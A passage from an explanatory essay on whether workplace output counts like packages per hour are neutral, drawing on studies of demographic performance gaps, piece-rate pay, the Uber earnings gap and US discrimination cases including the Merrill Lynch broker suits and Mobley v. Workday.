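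The advantage is clearer for simple arithmetic than for language models. In experiments published by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, language models' choices between people shifted with cues about gender and ethnicity, and even with the order of the candidates. Hiding the demographic cues helped, but the researchers still recommended monitoring results by group. Some of the advantage also disappears if managers can override the score. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* explains that managers' wish to protect working relationships can bring the bias back.

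Using the same formula everywhere also spreads its mistakes. A supervisor with a grudge affects one shift, but a flawed formula can affect every building a company runs, and a worker can't escape it by transferring. Applicants assessed by pymetrics models at several employers faced a similar problem. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, which is more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

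Automated systems do leave better records than supervisors who rely on impressions. The French supermarket study was possible because the chain had each cashier's daily scanning speed, and Bommasani and colleagues could rerun the hiring models for a given job on people who had never applied for it. An employer with a warehouse log can likewise recalculate last year's rankings, excluding the time a conveyor was stopped, and see which warnings would disappear.

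## The neutrality defence and the evidence for it

An employer accused of bias can reply that its metric is neutral, because the software counts everyone's packages in the same way and never uses anyone's sex, race or age. That may be true, but people use "neutral" for at least four different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

| Claim | What it means for packages per hour | What would refute it |
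|---|---|---|
| Blindness | The formula doesn't use sex, race, age or disability | One of them among the inputs |
| Uniformity | Everyone faces the same formula and cut-off | A manager who excuses men's idle minutes but not women's |
| Accuracy | The log holds the right number of packages | Lost scans, or a worker who scans printed barcodes |
| Fair attribution | Differences between rates reflect things workers can fairly be held to | Evidence that assignments, help or conditions caused the differences |

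In the hypothetical warehouse described earlier, men and women are equally good at the job, but women average 24 fewer units an hour. The employer is right that the system is blind, uniform and accurate, but wrong that it attributes output fairly, because circumstances cause the whole gap. An auditor who inspected only the code and the scanners would find nothing wrong.

Fair attribution is also the only one of these claims that is partly moral, because two people can agree on every cause of a picker's low rate and still disagree about which should count against her.

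The count can be useful even if fair attribution is false. The employer still needs it to work out how many lorries it can fill and how many pickers to schedule. It may also be a decent guide to skill. In an invented example, pickers' own contributions have a standard deviation of 20 units an hour, and everything else affecting their rates has a standard deviation of 15 and is unrelated to skill. The recorded rates then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²), or 25, and their correlation with skill is 20/25, or 0.8. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the picker with the higher rate is the better one in about 80% of pairs, well above the 50% expected by chance. But the count still gets about one pair in five wrong, and if women usually have the worse assignments, they will be the ones wrongly ranked lower in most of those pairs.

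### Counts against managers' opinions

An employer that stopped counting output would probably ask managers to rate people instead, and managers can be wrong about who does good work. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Gender Bias in Assessments of Teacher Performance* describes research in Ghana that compared head teachers' opinions with gains in pupils' test scores. Pupils taught by women gained more, but head teachers were 11 percentage points less likely to rate a woman as effective than a man. Test-score gains have their own problems, as the American value-added scores showed, but in this study women did better on them than in the head teachers' opinions.

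IZA World of Labor's *Decoding gender bias* reports a similar contrast for computer programmers. Evaluators who saw only the code rated men's and women's work about equally, and still did so when they also knew the programmer's sex. A gap between men's and women's ratings appeared on a platform where evaluators met programmers by video, and it grew with the length of the meeting. Counting packages with a formula involves no such meeting between evaluator and worker.

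*Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?* (Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser, 2025) found that managers generally rated White women above men, but rated people of colour below White employees.

If prejudiced opinions were the main cause of gaps between groups, the gaps should shrink when an employer replaces opinions with counts. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, tested this in a meta-analysis of many earlier studies of Black and White workers. They found that gaps on objective measures were about as large as gaps in ratings, or somewhat larger.

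The table gives their estimates as quoted in McKay and McDaniel's *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (2006). Each figure is a d value, which is the White workers' average minus the Black workers' average, divided by the standard deviation.

| Aspect of work | Objective measures | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.32 (774 people) | 0.09 (495 people) |
| Quality | 0.24 (2,538) | 0.20 (1,811) |
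| Job knowledge | 0.55 (2,027) | 0.15 (1,231) |
| Absence | 0.23 (1,413) | 0.13 (642) |

Quantity is the measure closest to packages per hour. If rates have a standard deviation of 30 units an hour, as in the earlier examples, a d of 0.32 is a gap of 9.6 units and a d of 0.09 is a gap of 2.7. A cutoff that flags 5% of White workers would flag about 9.3% of Black workers with the larger gap and 6.0% with the smaller one. On these figures, an employer that switched from ratings to counts would make its results more unequal.

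This is awkward for the defence, but a smaller gap isn't necessarily less biased. Supervisors may know who had the worst machine and allow for it, or they may inflate Black workers' ratings to avoid legal trouble, a possibility that McKay and McDaniel raise. Ratings are also noisier than counts, which shrinks d, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Correcting for noise with the reliabilities that Roth and colleagues assumed (0.8 for objective measures and 0.6 for ratings) would raise the two figures for quantity only to 0.36 and 0.12.

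The figures also don't show why the objective gap exists. Roth and colleagues excluded studies of employers known to have given the two groups different opportunities to perform, such as police forces that sent Black and White officers to areas with different crime rates. But few employers record such differences, so some of the remaining gap could still come from assignments, and some from skill.

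The comparison for quantity also rests on little data. It compares three samples of workers with five, and the two sets contain mostly different people. Assuming that 30% of the workers in each set were Black, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 0.23 about 7% of the time.

Other meta-analyses differ on whether the gap is larger in objective measures or in ratings. *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* (Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman, 1986) used 53 samples that had both kinds of measure for the same workers, which makes the comparison fairer. It found an overall d of 0.21 for objective measures and 0.20 for ratings. For indicators such as units produced and complaints, the gap was 0.16 in objective measures and 0.22 in ratings. A 2002 analysis by Chung-Yan and Cronshaw found a wider difference, with 0.12 for objective measures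 and 0.30 for ratings. McKay and McDaniel's own analysis, the largest of these, found 0.22 for objective measures and 0.28 for ratings. When they removed data from the US government's validation studies of an aptitude test, both figures were 0.21.

So counting output won't necessarily narrow a racial gap or widen it. Managers can also weigh counts differently for different groups of workers. Kraiger and Ford (1990), in *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, combined 25 studies and found that supervisors' ratings followed measured work performance more closely for Black workers than for White ones. One possible reason is that supervisors judged Black workers by their numbers but gave White workers credit for other things.

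The defence is right that counting finished work prevents a manager from misjudging it. But a manager can still influence how much work gets finished, which is how bias entered the brokers' accounts and the French cashiers' scanning speeds.

### Buying packages, not judging people

An employer can also defend the count without claiming that it attributes output fairly. A bakery that sells 100 loaves is paid for 100, and its customers don't owe it extra because its oven is old. Similarly, a picker who moves 270 packages has given the employer 270 packages to ship, even if fatigue, bad luck or her height slowed her down. Colleagues who moved 300 might reasonably object to earning no more than she does.

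The comparison is flawed because the bakery owns its oven, while the picker doesn't choose her aisle or her scanner. She is more like a baker whose customer supplies the flour. If the flour arrived late, few people would let the customer fine the baker for the missing loaves. In the earlier example, two equally good pickers handle 300 items an hour in a near zone and 200 in a far one. At 10 cents an item, one earns $30 an hour and the other $20, and the employer could reverse their earnings by swapping their zones. The $10 difference comes from the employer's decision, so the employer can't use it to judge either picker.

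Employers can reasonably reply that somebody has to work in the far zone, that measuring every obstacle costs money, and that they don't cause some of the obstacles. If they had to make up for all the output that people lose through illness or age, they might quietly avoid hiring people whose output seems likely to fall for those reasons.

That last point is serious, but it is about who should bear a cost and doesn't make the slower picker worse at the job. The expense of measuring is also a poor excuse, because the scan log already records each item's location and the employer could use it to set a higher piece rate for the far zone.

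The argument from output is therefore most convincing when the employer pays per item, has little influence over how many items each person handles, and draws no conclusion about anyone's effort.

### A pay gap among Uber drivers

Uber's American drivers came fairly close to meeting those conditions. They chose when and where to drive, and Uber paid them by a formula that took no account of sex. Cook, Diamond and colleagues, in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, studied more than a million of them and found that women still earned about 7% less per hour than men. According to Uber's summary of the study, three factors "completely explain" the gap:

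- Men had more experience on the platform, and drivers earn more as they learn. This accounts for a third of the gap.
- Men drove 2.2% faster, which accounts for half.
- Men drove in places with shorter waits and more surge pricing (higher fares when demand is high), which accounts for the rest.

If men earned $20 an hour, women would earn $18.60. About 47 cents of the $1.40 difference would come from experience, 70 cents from speed and 23 cents from location. The share for speed looks large, because driving 2.2% faster should allow at most about 2.2% more trips of the same length in an hour, so it may partly reflect something else that fast drivers do.

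This is the best evidence that a gap can arise even when the firm treats men and women the same. Anyone who infers from an unequal average that a manager must have been unfair should have to explain why the same reasoning wouldn't apply here.

But explaining a gap doesn't justify it. Drivers who go faster finish more trips, and may also have more accidents, which a count of trips leaves out. Explaining part of the gap by experience leaves open why women had less of it. In the published version of the paper, Cook and colleagues describe location as a matter of "preferences and constraints", and the difference between the two matters for responsibility. A driver who avoids a busy district because she dislikes it and one who avoids it at night because she has been threatened there have both made a choice, but it is harder to say that the second simply preferred the lower pay.

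Warehouse pickers have much less choice about where they work. They can't log off and try another aisle, so a gap due to location reflects workers' own choices less among pickers than among drivers.

Uber's pay system has also changed. Binns, Stein and Datta (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in Britain, drivers' pay fell and became less predictable, they waited longer for jobs, and inequality between them increased. Greater inequality between individual drivers may or may not mean a wider gap between men and women, and researchers outside the company usually can't check whether it does. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025), a study of Chicago, used trip records that contained no information about the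 drivers.

### Small gaps under piece rates

Factories that pay by the piece have a longer record of measuring men and women by the same count. *Are Female Workers Less Productive Than Male Workers?* (Meyersson Milgrom, Petersen and Snartland, 2006) compared the wages of men and women in the same blue-collar occupation at the same workplace, some on piece rates and others paid for their time. If piece-rate wages reflect output, the gap between men's and women's piece-rate wages is a gap in productivity. In typically male-dominated industries, the piece-rate wage gap was 1% in Sweden, 2% in the United States and 3% in Norway.

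The gap was larger among people paid for their time, and the researchers attribute about two-thirds of that larger gap to productivity. For instance, if women earned 3% less than men on time rates and 2% less on piece rates, productivity would explain 2 of the 3 percentage points. In a 1998 version of the paper, Meyerson and colleagues attributed the remaining third to discrimination. By 2006, they said it could reflect discrimination, experience or other factors.

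Women on piece rates earned more than men in work thought to suit women, and less in work thought to suit men. Under time rates, the pay gap between men and women was about the same in both kinds of work. This supports the defence better than the small averages do, because it suggests that pay based on output can reward strengths that a fixed wage doesn't.

Some women may choose piece rates for this reason. In Norway and the United States, women were more likely than men to be paid this way. Jirjahn and Stephan (2001), in *Time Pay versus Piece Rates*, consider three explanations for this kind of pattern: that objective measures leave less room for wage discrimination, that women expect to stay in a job for less time, and that they want more flexibility.

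A small gap in output can hide a larger difference in skill, as seems to have happened among the French cashiers. The comparison also leaves out unequal access to jobs, since it covers only people already in the same job. The wage gap was wider at ages when women tend to have the most family obligations, which may be an example of an unrecorded constraint.

In some jobs, the output gap between men and women is not small. *Male-Female Productivity Differentials*, a study of piece-rate tree planters in British Columbia, looked at whether men planted more because they responded more strongly to the incentive. Women responded slightly more than men, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The remaining explanation is what the study calls ability. Men may be faster on average in heavy outdoor work, and critics of output counts have to allow for that.

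A small average gap is most reassuring when pay rises in proportion to output. Under a piece rate, the Norwegian gap of 3% would make women's average pay 3% lower than men's. But in a warehouse with average rates of 300 for men and 291 for women, the same gap led to warnings for 8.9% of women and 5% of men. With the same spread of rates, a 1% gap would lead to warnings for about 6.1% of women.

### Who controls the cause, and what the employer does with the count

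Whether it is fair to hold workers accountable for a low count depends on what made it low and what happens to them as a result. The entries below are moral judgements, not legal ones.

| Who controls the cause | Pay per item | Coaching | Warning or dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker, who takes long phone breaks | Fair | Useful | Fair if the standard is reasonable |
| The employer, who assigns a far zone | Unfair unless the price per item makes up for it | Useful if the coach looks at the zone too | Unfair, and a replacement would be just as slow |
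| Neither, as with a difficult pregnancy | Disputed | Useful if it leads to support | Hard to defend if the worker could do the job with ordinary adjustments |

In the invented warehouse, the harm from the 24-unit gap depends on how the employer uses the metric. Under a piece rate, the gap costs women about 8% of their pay. If the employer instead sets a warning threshold that 5% of men fall below, about 20% of women get a warning, assuming rates have a standard deviation of 30 units. If the employer uses low rates only to decide whom to coach, a woman with a low rate loses perhaps half an hour to a conversation she didn't need, and a good coach may notice the bulky items. Coaching is no longer harmless if the employer records it as the first step towards dismissal.

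The employer controls most of what goes into assignments, help and conditions, which together account for 21 of the 24 units in the gap. If it evened these out between men and women, a gap of 3 units would remain, and a line that flags 5% of men would flag about 6% of women. The employer could then defend the count much more easily, though it would still have to consider the women whose lower counts make up the last 3 units.

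Real causes don't always fit one row. A picker who works slowly because she follows the safety rules controls her speed, but nobody should want her to change it. The same goes for a driver who keeps to the speed limit. Workers' control over a result is a good reason to hold them to it only if the employer would be happy for them to do what raises it.

When managers supply part of a measure, how the measure is used can also affect how biased it is. In *Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers*, Brown (2025) describes an experiment with 3,600 employees at 250 schools in Pakistan. At randomly chosen schools, managers' evaluations determined teachers' raises. At the others, the evaluations served only as feedback. Men and women of similar productivity got nearly identical scores when the evaluations were only feedback, but women's raises were 20% lower when the evaluations determined pay.

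The managers didn't seem to think that women taught worse. In a follow-up survey about hypothetical teachers, they favoured teachers whose spouse had no job, but only when deciding on raises. Men at these schools were more likely than women to be the only earner in their household. Brown also randomly assigned managers to observe some teachers more often, and there is suggestive evidence that this closed about two-thirds of the gap.

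An employer can fairly cite this finding in favour of counts, because better information about performance left less room for favouritism. But a warehouse manager who decides which idle minutes to excuse is in a similar position to those managers. An audit done while the scores are used only for feedback could find no bias, but it could still appear once the same scores decide who keeps a job.

### Choosing what to count

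Even an accurate count depends on an earlier decision about what to count. *Productivity and age* (Börsch-Supan and Weiss, 2007) shows how much this decision can matter for older workers, using data on 3,824 people who worked in 100 teams at a Mercedes-Benz truck plant in Germany over 973 days between 2003 and 2006.

The conveyor moved at the same speed for every team, so a count of trucks would have shown no difference between young and old workers, but mistakes varied. Inspectors at the end of the line recorded 8,564 errors, traced them to work stations and gave each a weight from 5 to 95, depending on what it cost to put right. The average weight was 11. The plant's works council, which represents employees, had vetoed any link between errors and named individuals, so the researchers used anonymised data on each team. Holidays, sick leave and cover for absent colleagues changed each team's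 members from day to day, and the researchers used those changes to estimate the effect of age.

Older workers made more errors, but their errors were less severe. Between the ages of 25 and 60, average severity fell by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points with each year of age. When the researchers added up the errors, weighted by severity, they found no decline in performance up to at least age 60.

| Measure | Result for older workers |
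|---|---|
| Trucks completed | No difference, because the line set the pace |
| Number of errors | Worse |
| Average severity of an error | Better |
| Total severity of errors | No worse up to age 60 |

A ranking could flip if, for example, a 30-year-old made two errors with a weight of 30 each and a 58-year-old made four with a weight of 10 each. The older worker would have twice as many errors but a lower weighted total, 40 instead of 60. A manager who ranked the two by number of errors would warn the older worker, who did less damage, and could truthfully say that the formula ignored age and counted only real errors.

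The result comes from one plant, where only about 5% of the workers were over 55. Weaker workers may have retired early, which would make those who stayed look better, although the researchers compared people with themselves over time to reduce this problem. Experience also seems to explain much of the result. Among teams with the same average time in the job, older ones tended to have a higher total severity. Someone who joined the plant at 55 might therefore not do as well as someone who had grown old there.

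On days above 30 °C with humidity over 70%, older teams did worse than usual, while younger ones did better. The plant installed air conditioning in the assembly hall after 2006.

Börsch-Supan and Weiss measured teams partly because older workers may spend time helping younger ones, which an individual count would miss.

An employer who chose the count most favourable to older workers would be no more neutral than one who chose the least favourable. The plant had a reason unrelated to age for preferring total severity, since the weights followed the cost of repairs. A warehouse that ranks people by packages per hour, without counting broken ones, would also need a reason unrelated to age.

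## How courts treat output measures with unequal results

An American court can require an employer to give that kind of reason, but only after the worker has proved several other things. The rules go back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at its North Carolina power station only in the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. On the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, took effect, the company began to require new staff in the better-paid departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as have a high-school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined without a diploma continued to do the jobs well.

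The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers anyway, because the company hadn't shown that the diploma or the tests had anything to do with how well people did the work.

### The test in five steps

Congress wrote a version of this rule into Title VII in 1991. For a warehouse that warns its slowest pickers, it works like this:

1. The worker identifies a particular practice, such as warning the bottom 5% each week. If the parts of a decision can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice.
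2. The worker shows a significant disparity, for instance that women get far more warnings than men.
3. The worker shows that the practice caused the disparity.
4. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
5. If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with a less unequal result, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

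The size of the workforce affects whether a disparity counts as statistically significant. Suppose a warehouse warns 50 of its 1,000 men and 45 of its 500 women (invented figures). The gap between 5% and 9% is about three standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. Courts often look for a gap of about two standard errors. If a smaller warehouse warns 10 of its 200 men and 9 of its 100 women, the percentages are the same, but the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, and a court could attribute it to chance.

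Employers should find it fairly easy to prove that picking speed is related to the job. They are more vulnerable to the argument that a less discriminatory measure was available. In the earlier example of near and far zones, comparing pickers only within a zone would remove the gap between men and women. The employer would find it hard to explain refusing to do this, because its scan log already records everyone's location.

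A worker who wins a claim based on unequal results recovers less money than one who proves intentional discrimination. The court can order the employer to change the practice and pay lost wages, but it can't award compensatory or punitive damages. Age claims of this kind are harder to win under federal law, because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

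### Teams and inherited accounts at Merrill Lynch

In 2012, an appeals court reached opposite results in two lawsuits by largely the same group of Black stockbrokers. One lawsuit challenged policies that influenced how much brokers could sell, and the other challenged a bonus based on what they had sold.

George McReynolds sued Merrill Lynch in 2005, and 16 other brokers joined the following year. The firm paid brokers according to their "production credits", in essence the commissions on the client money they managed. A grid gave higher commission rates to brokers with more credits. The grid took no account of race. The brokers didn't dispute this, but argued that the firm steered them away from the most lucrative work.

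Judge Posner (2012), in *George McReynolds, et al v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner*, described the two company-wide policies at issue. The teaming policy let brokers in the same office form teams, share clients and choose new team members. Under the account distribution policy, brokers in an office competed for a departing colleague's clients. The company's criteria included how much revenue each competing broker had generated and how many clients each had kept.

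According to the plaintiffs, white brokers tended to choose other white brokers as teammates, so the teams worked like "little fraternities", in Posner's phrase. A new member got credit for part of the team's existing revenue. That credit helped the member win accounts when somebody left, and those accounts helped the member win more in the next round, which Posner called a "spiral effect".

Suppose two brokers each bring in $200,000 of revenue by their own efforts, and one of them joins a team that credits her with another $50,000 (invented figures). The firm then divides a pool of accounts worth $90,000 a year in proportion to revenue, so she gets $50,000 and he gets $40,000. Their totals are now $300,000 and $240,000, although each has found the same amount of business. This is close to what Madden found in the brokerages' account transfers, except that here the inequality could begin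 with colleagues' choices.

The appeal was about whether 700 current and former brokers could challenge the policies together in a class action, which the trial judge had refused to allow. The Supreme Court had recently ruled in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* that more than a million women couldn't sue Wal-Mart as a group over pay and promotion, because local managers had made the decisions and no company policy tied those decisions together. Merrill Lynch's 135 regional directors had discretion too, since they could veto teams and add to the criteria for accounts.

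Posner reversed that decision. He imagined a police department that lets each officer choose a junior partner, where men never choose women and white officers never choose Black ones. The department doesn't intend to discriminate, but it made the rule that lets officers choose, so it would have to justify the result. Top management likewise set Merrill Lynch's policies. Even if some local managers would have discriminated without those policies, a court could ask whether the policies made the discrimination worse and whether business necessity justified them.

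He stressed that the court had not found discrimination, and that Black brokers' lower average earnings "may have different causes altogether". Crowell & Moring's *Seventh Circuit Authorizes An "Issue Class Action" in Response to Dukes* (2012), a law firm's note for employers, called the possible consequences "worrisome". It objected mainly to the procedure, doubting that courts should borrow a method from mass accident and product cases, in which they settle one shared question for everybody and leave each person's losses to separate trials.

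Merrill Lynch asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Thompson, 2013, *The sad, unsurprising end to McReynolds v. Merrill Lynch*). The Court declined, and in 2013 the firm agreed to pay $160 million to settle. No court decided whether the policies had put Black brokers at a disadvantage.

### A bonus based on past production

Bank of America announced in September 2008 that it would buy Merrill Lynch, and the two companies offered brokers bonuses to stay. The size of each bonus depended on the broker's production credits up to that month. McReynolds and others sued again, arguing that discrimination had reduced their credits, so a bonus based on credits repeated the discrimination.

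Suppose two equally able brokers have credits of $500,000 and $400,000, and the whole difference comes from unfair policies on teams and accounts. If the bonus is 20% of credits, they get $100,000 and $80,000. Is the $20,000 difference unlawful?

In September 2012 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, said the bonus scheme itself was lawful. It relied on section 703(h) of Title VII, which lets employers apply different standards of compensation under a seniority system, a merit system, or "a system which measures earnings by quantity or quality of production". To defeat such a system, a worker has to show that the employer intended to discriminate, not just that the results were unequal.

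Judge Sykes (2012) based the decision in *George McReynolds, et al. v. Merrill Lynch & Co., Inc* largely on *Teamsters*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about seniority among lorry drivers. Past discrimination had kept some workers out of the better driving jobs, so they had less seniority there than they should have had. The Supreme Court held that those who had suffered discrimination after Title VII took effect could get extra seniority as a remedy, but that the seniority system was still lawful because it applied to all races alike and nobody had set it up to discriminate.

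Sykes treated the bonuses the same way. If the policies on teams and accounts were unlawful, the brokers could use their original lawsuit to recover the money those policies had cost them, including any lost bonuses. In the example, the $20,000 would be part of the remedy for the unfair accounts. The discriminatory "inputs" were "legally irrelevant" to whether the bonus scheme was lawful.

The brokers argued that the bonus differences did result from an intention to discriminate, because intentional discrimination had lowered their credits. Sykes answered that the wording refers to the employer's standards of compensation, not to the amounts people end up with. The brokers also had to allege facts suggesting that the companies chose the scheme because it would pay Black brokers less, not just that the companies knew it would, and the court thought they had offered only conclusions.

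Another argument rested on the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, which restarts the deadline for a claim each time an employer pays wages affected by a discriminatory decision. Sykes replied that the act changes when people can sue but doesn't make a lawful scheme unlawful. The act could still give workers another chance to challenge old decisions about accounts, which matters if they can challenge only the inputs.

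### Why *Griggs* didn't save the claim

The brokers compared production credits to the tests at Duke Power, which hadn't measured fitness for the job. They argued that the credits didn't measure the quality of a broker's work.

Sykes thought the cases were quite different. The brokers said in their own complaint that credits reflected the commissions earned on the money each broker managed, which she called "about as direct a measure of production as one could imagine" in financial services. She also rejected the idea that the exemption covers only piecework on physical goods, since the statute mentions quality as well as quantity and contains no such limit.

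The distinction makes sense if the law protects the measurement of output. An aptitude test is a proxy for the ability to do a job, and is of little use to an employer if it doesn't predict that ability. A commission is part of what the firm is trying to earn. Sykes went further and said that brokers who invest their clients' assets more successfully earn more credits. That may be true of two brokers with equal accounts. But if two equally successful brokers each earn the firm 1% of their clients' assets a year, one with $40 million of inherited accounts produces $400,000 and one with $20 million produces $200,000. The credits accurately measure revenue in both cases, but the brokers disputed whether that revenue was fairly attributed.

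The court left room for claims about subjective scores. If Black brokers had done similar work to white brokers but received worse reviews, and those reviews had determined pay, Merrill Lynch couldn't have protected the scheme just by calling it production-based.

In July 2011, the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, sided with the brokers (Rubenstein, 2011, *EEOC Asks 7th Circ. To Revive Merrill Brokers' Bias Suit*). It argued that the workers in *Teamsters* had suffered obvious harm when the discrimination happened and could have challenged it then, whereas at Merrill Lynch the lower bonus was the first tangible result of the unfair allocation of accounts. Sykes called this distinction "odd" and pointed out that the brokers themselves said the policies had lowered their pay for years, but she did not decide whether the distinction was valid in theory.

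The EEOC's argument would fit some warehouses better. Suppose an employer pays all pickers the same hourly wage and keeps sending women to the far zone. Their pay doesn't change, so they have little reason to sue. A year later the employer introduces a bonus based on last year's rates, and their assignments to the far zone cost them money for the first time. It is uncertain whether a court would accept the argument in that case.

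SIFMA's *Brief of the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association* (2011), which the bankers' association and the US Chamber of Commerce joined, defended the exemption for employers generally. It warned that the brokers' reading would "wreak havoc" on pay schemes covering millions of people. It also stressed that workers could still challenge discrimination in the inputs, as the brokers were already doing. To use that safeguard, however, a worker has to find out how the employer distributes assignments and help, which employers seldom record as carefully as output.

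### Does the exemption cover a warning for a low rate?

A picker paid $20 an hour earns $200 in a ten-hour shift whether she handles 270 units an hour or 300. The employer counts her production but doesn't use it to measure her earnings. On a plain reading, the words about production in section 703(h) therefore don't cover a warning for a low rate, so she could challenge an unequal pattern of warnings without proving intent. The Merrill Lynch decision was about bonuses and didn't settle whether those words cover warnings.

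The section also mentions "different terms, conditions, or privileges of employment", which an employer could argue include discipline. But those differences must still come from one of the protected systems, and Sykes described the exemption as covering "compensation systems based on quantity or quality of production".

The employer could also call its ranking a merit system. The section protects only a "bona fide" merit system, and Sykes accepted earlier rulings that a system doesn't qualify if it doesn't measure merit. The employer would then have to defend packages per hour as a measure of how good a worker is, which is harder than defending the accuracy of the count. An overall score that includes time off task would be even harder to defend as mechanical if managers decide which idle minutes to excuse.

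The table applies this reading to four uses of the same count. Its entries are an interpretation of the text, not a summary of court rulings.

| What the employer does | Does section 703(h) protect it from a claim based only on unequal results? |
|---|---|
| Pays a bonus for each package | Very probably |
| Gives the fastest pickers a higher hourly wage | Probably, if the wage system measures production or merit |
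| Warns or dismisses hourly-paid pickers for a low rate | Doubtful, unless the ranking counts as a genuine merit system |
| Decides who works in the far zone | Probably not, because this is an input |

If this reading is right, the law gives the most protection to piece rates, which are the least harmful use of an output count. A small gap in output matters much less under a piece rate than at a cut-off.

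The burden of proof may also vary. According to the EEOC, under the Equal Pay Act, a separate federal law on men's and women's pay, the employer has to prove a defence based on the quantity or quality of production. Merrill Lynch won the bonus case on the wording of the complaint, before it had to prove anything about how the scheme worked.

### Saying exactly what the practice is

Many claims fail before a court considers necessity or exemptions. Michele Obrien, a former Amazon warehouse worker, claimed in a 2021 lawsuit that Amazon's quotas violated California law by discriminating against workers over 40. She tried three times to write an adequate complaint.

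In *Obrien v. Amazon.Com Inc* (2022), the Northern District of California dismissed the first version of Obrien's complaint. Obrien had blamed Amazon's "rate of production and/or work production quotas". Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley asked what the rate was, which tasks it applied to, and whether there was a rate or instead a quota. Obrien had also asserted, without supporting facts, that older workers were transferred, demoted and fired more often. She asked for access to Amazon's records to find out whether she had a claim. The judge refused because a plaintiff needs an adequate complaint before she can demand the other side's evidence.

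The second version of Obrien's complaint failed in June 2022. In the third, she alleged that Amazon required between 150 and 300 items an hour, depending on the job, and that older workers were more likely to get hurt trying to keep up. Judge Kandis Westmore dismissed the case for good on 27 January 2023. Westmore reasoned that people lose strength as they get older but don't necessarily get hurt more often or miss their quotas (Wiessner, *Amazon beats claim that warehouse quotas are biased against older workers*, 2023). Obrien still hadn't shown a disparity in injuries between workers over 40 and warehouse workers as a whole, according to Law360's *Obrien v. Amazon.Com Inc. et al*. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Warehouse Worker Loses Age Bias Suit Over Hourly Quotas* (2023) reported that the court did not allow a fourth attempt because of the repeated failures.

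Westmore is right about strength. At the Mercedes plant, older workers' total performance held up even though the work was physical. A worker who claims that a quota hurts older people needs figures for that quota.

Amazon has the figures a worker would need to challenge its output measures. It told Reuters that it doesn't require "specific productivity speeds or targets", so a worker who alleges a fixed quota may be describing the system wrongly, and one who alleges only a vague expectation hasn't identified a practice to challenge. State laws that make employers describe their quotas in writing could help workers identify the practice, but wouldn't give them the warning rates of older and younger colleagues.

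Amy Fujishige's claim about height and tall shelves was more specific, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California faulted her for challenging a ranking that combined several factors, some of them unknown. Title VII's exception for processes that can't be separated seems to fit that situation. But she had sued under California law, and she would have had to persuade the judge that the factors couldn't be separated. A score that adds up known parts can usually be separated once someone has the formula.

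### One scoring system as one policy

A judge in the same federal district took a more generous view of scoring software in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none, and that its AI disadvantages applicants because of race, age and disability.

His first complaint failed in January 2024, partly because it didn't identify specific practices that caused a disparity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. After he added more detail, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims continue but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to Dorrian's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

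In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the age claim. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats Workday's system for scoring, sorting, ranking or screening applicants as a "unified policy". One Workday tool compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

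Workday objected that there was no single policy, because employers could switch the AI features on or off, a tool might behave differently for different employers, and applicants had different qualifications. Lin answered that in nearly every large case of this kind, some branches of an organisation show more of an effect than others, and some show none. Whether the system disadvantages people over 40 still has the same answer for everybody it scored. If an employer had chosen all the screening criteria itself and Workday had only applied them, that employer's applicants would not be in the group.

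The same reasoning could help warehouse workers. They could define the practice as scoring everyone with one formula and warning those at the bottom, so they wouldn't need a separate case for every aisle and manager. Posner's reasoning about company-wide policies at Merrill Lynch also supports this.

But the order left open whether the software discriminates. At this stage Mobley needed only "substantial allegations" that the applicants were in a similar position, and Workday can ask the court to split up the group after more evidence comes in. Mobley had already persuaded the judge that his account of a disparity was plausible, which Obrien never did. His case also involves far more people than Obrien's. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so even a small effect might show up in the statistics.

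Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed because the plaintiffs said Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also let one plaintiff argue that software can infer illness from patterns such as medical leave and screen people out for it. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiff hadn't asked permission to add it.

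### Piecework at a Danish pottery

Under European law, an employer that keeps its formula obscure may have to justify unequal results. The leading case on piecework is *Royal Copenhagen* (C-400/93), which the European Court of Justice decided in 1995.

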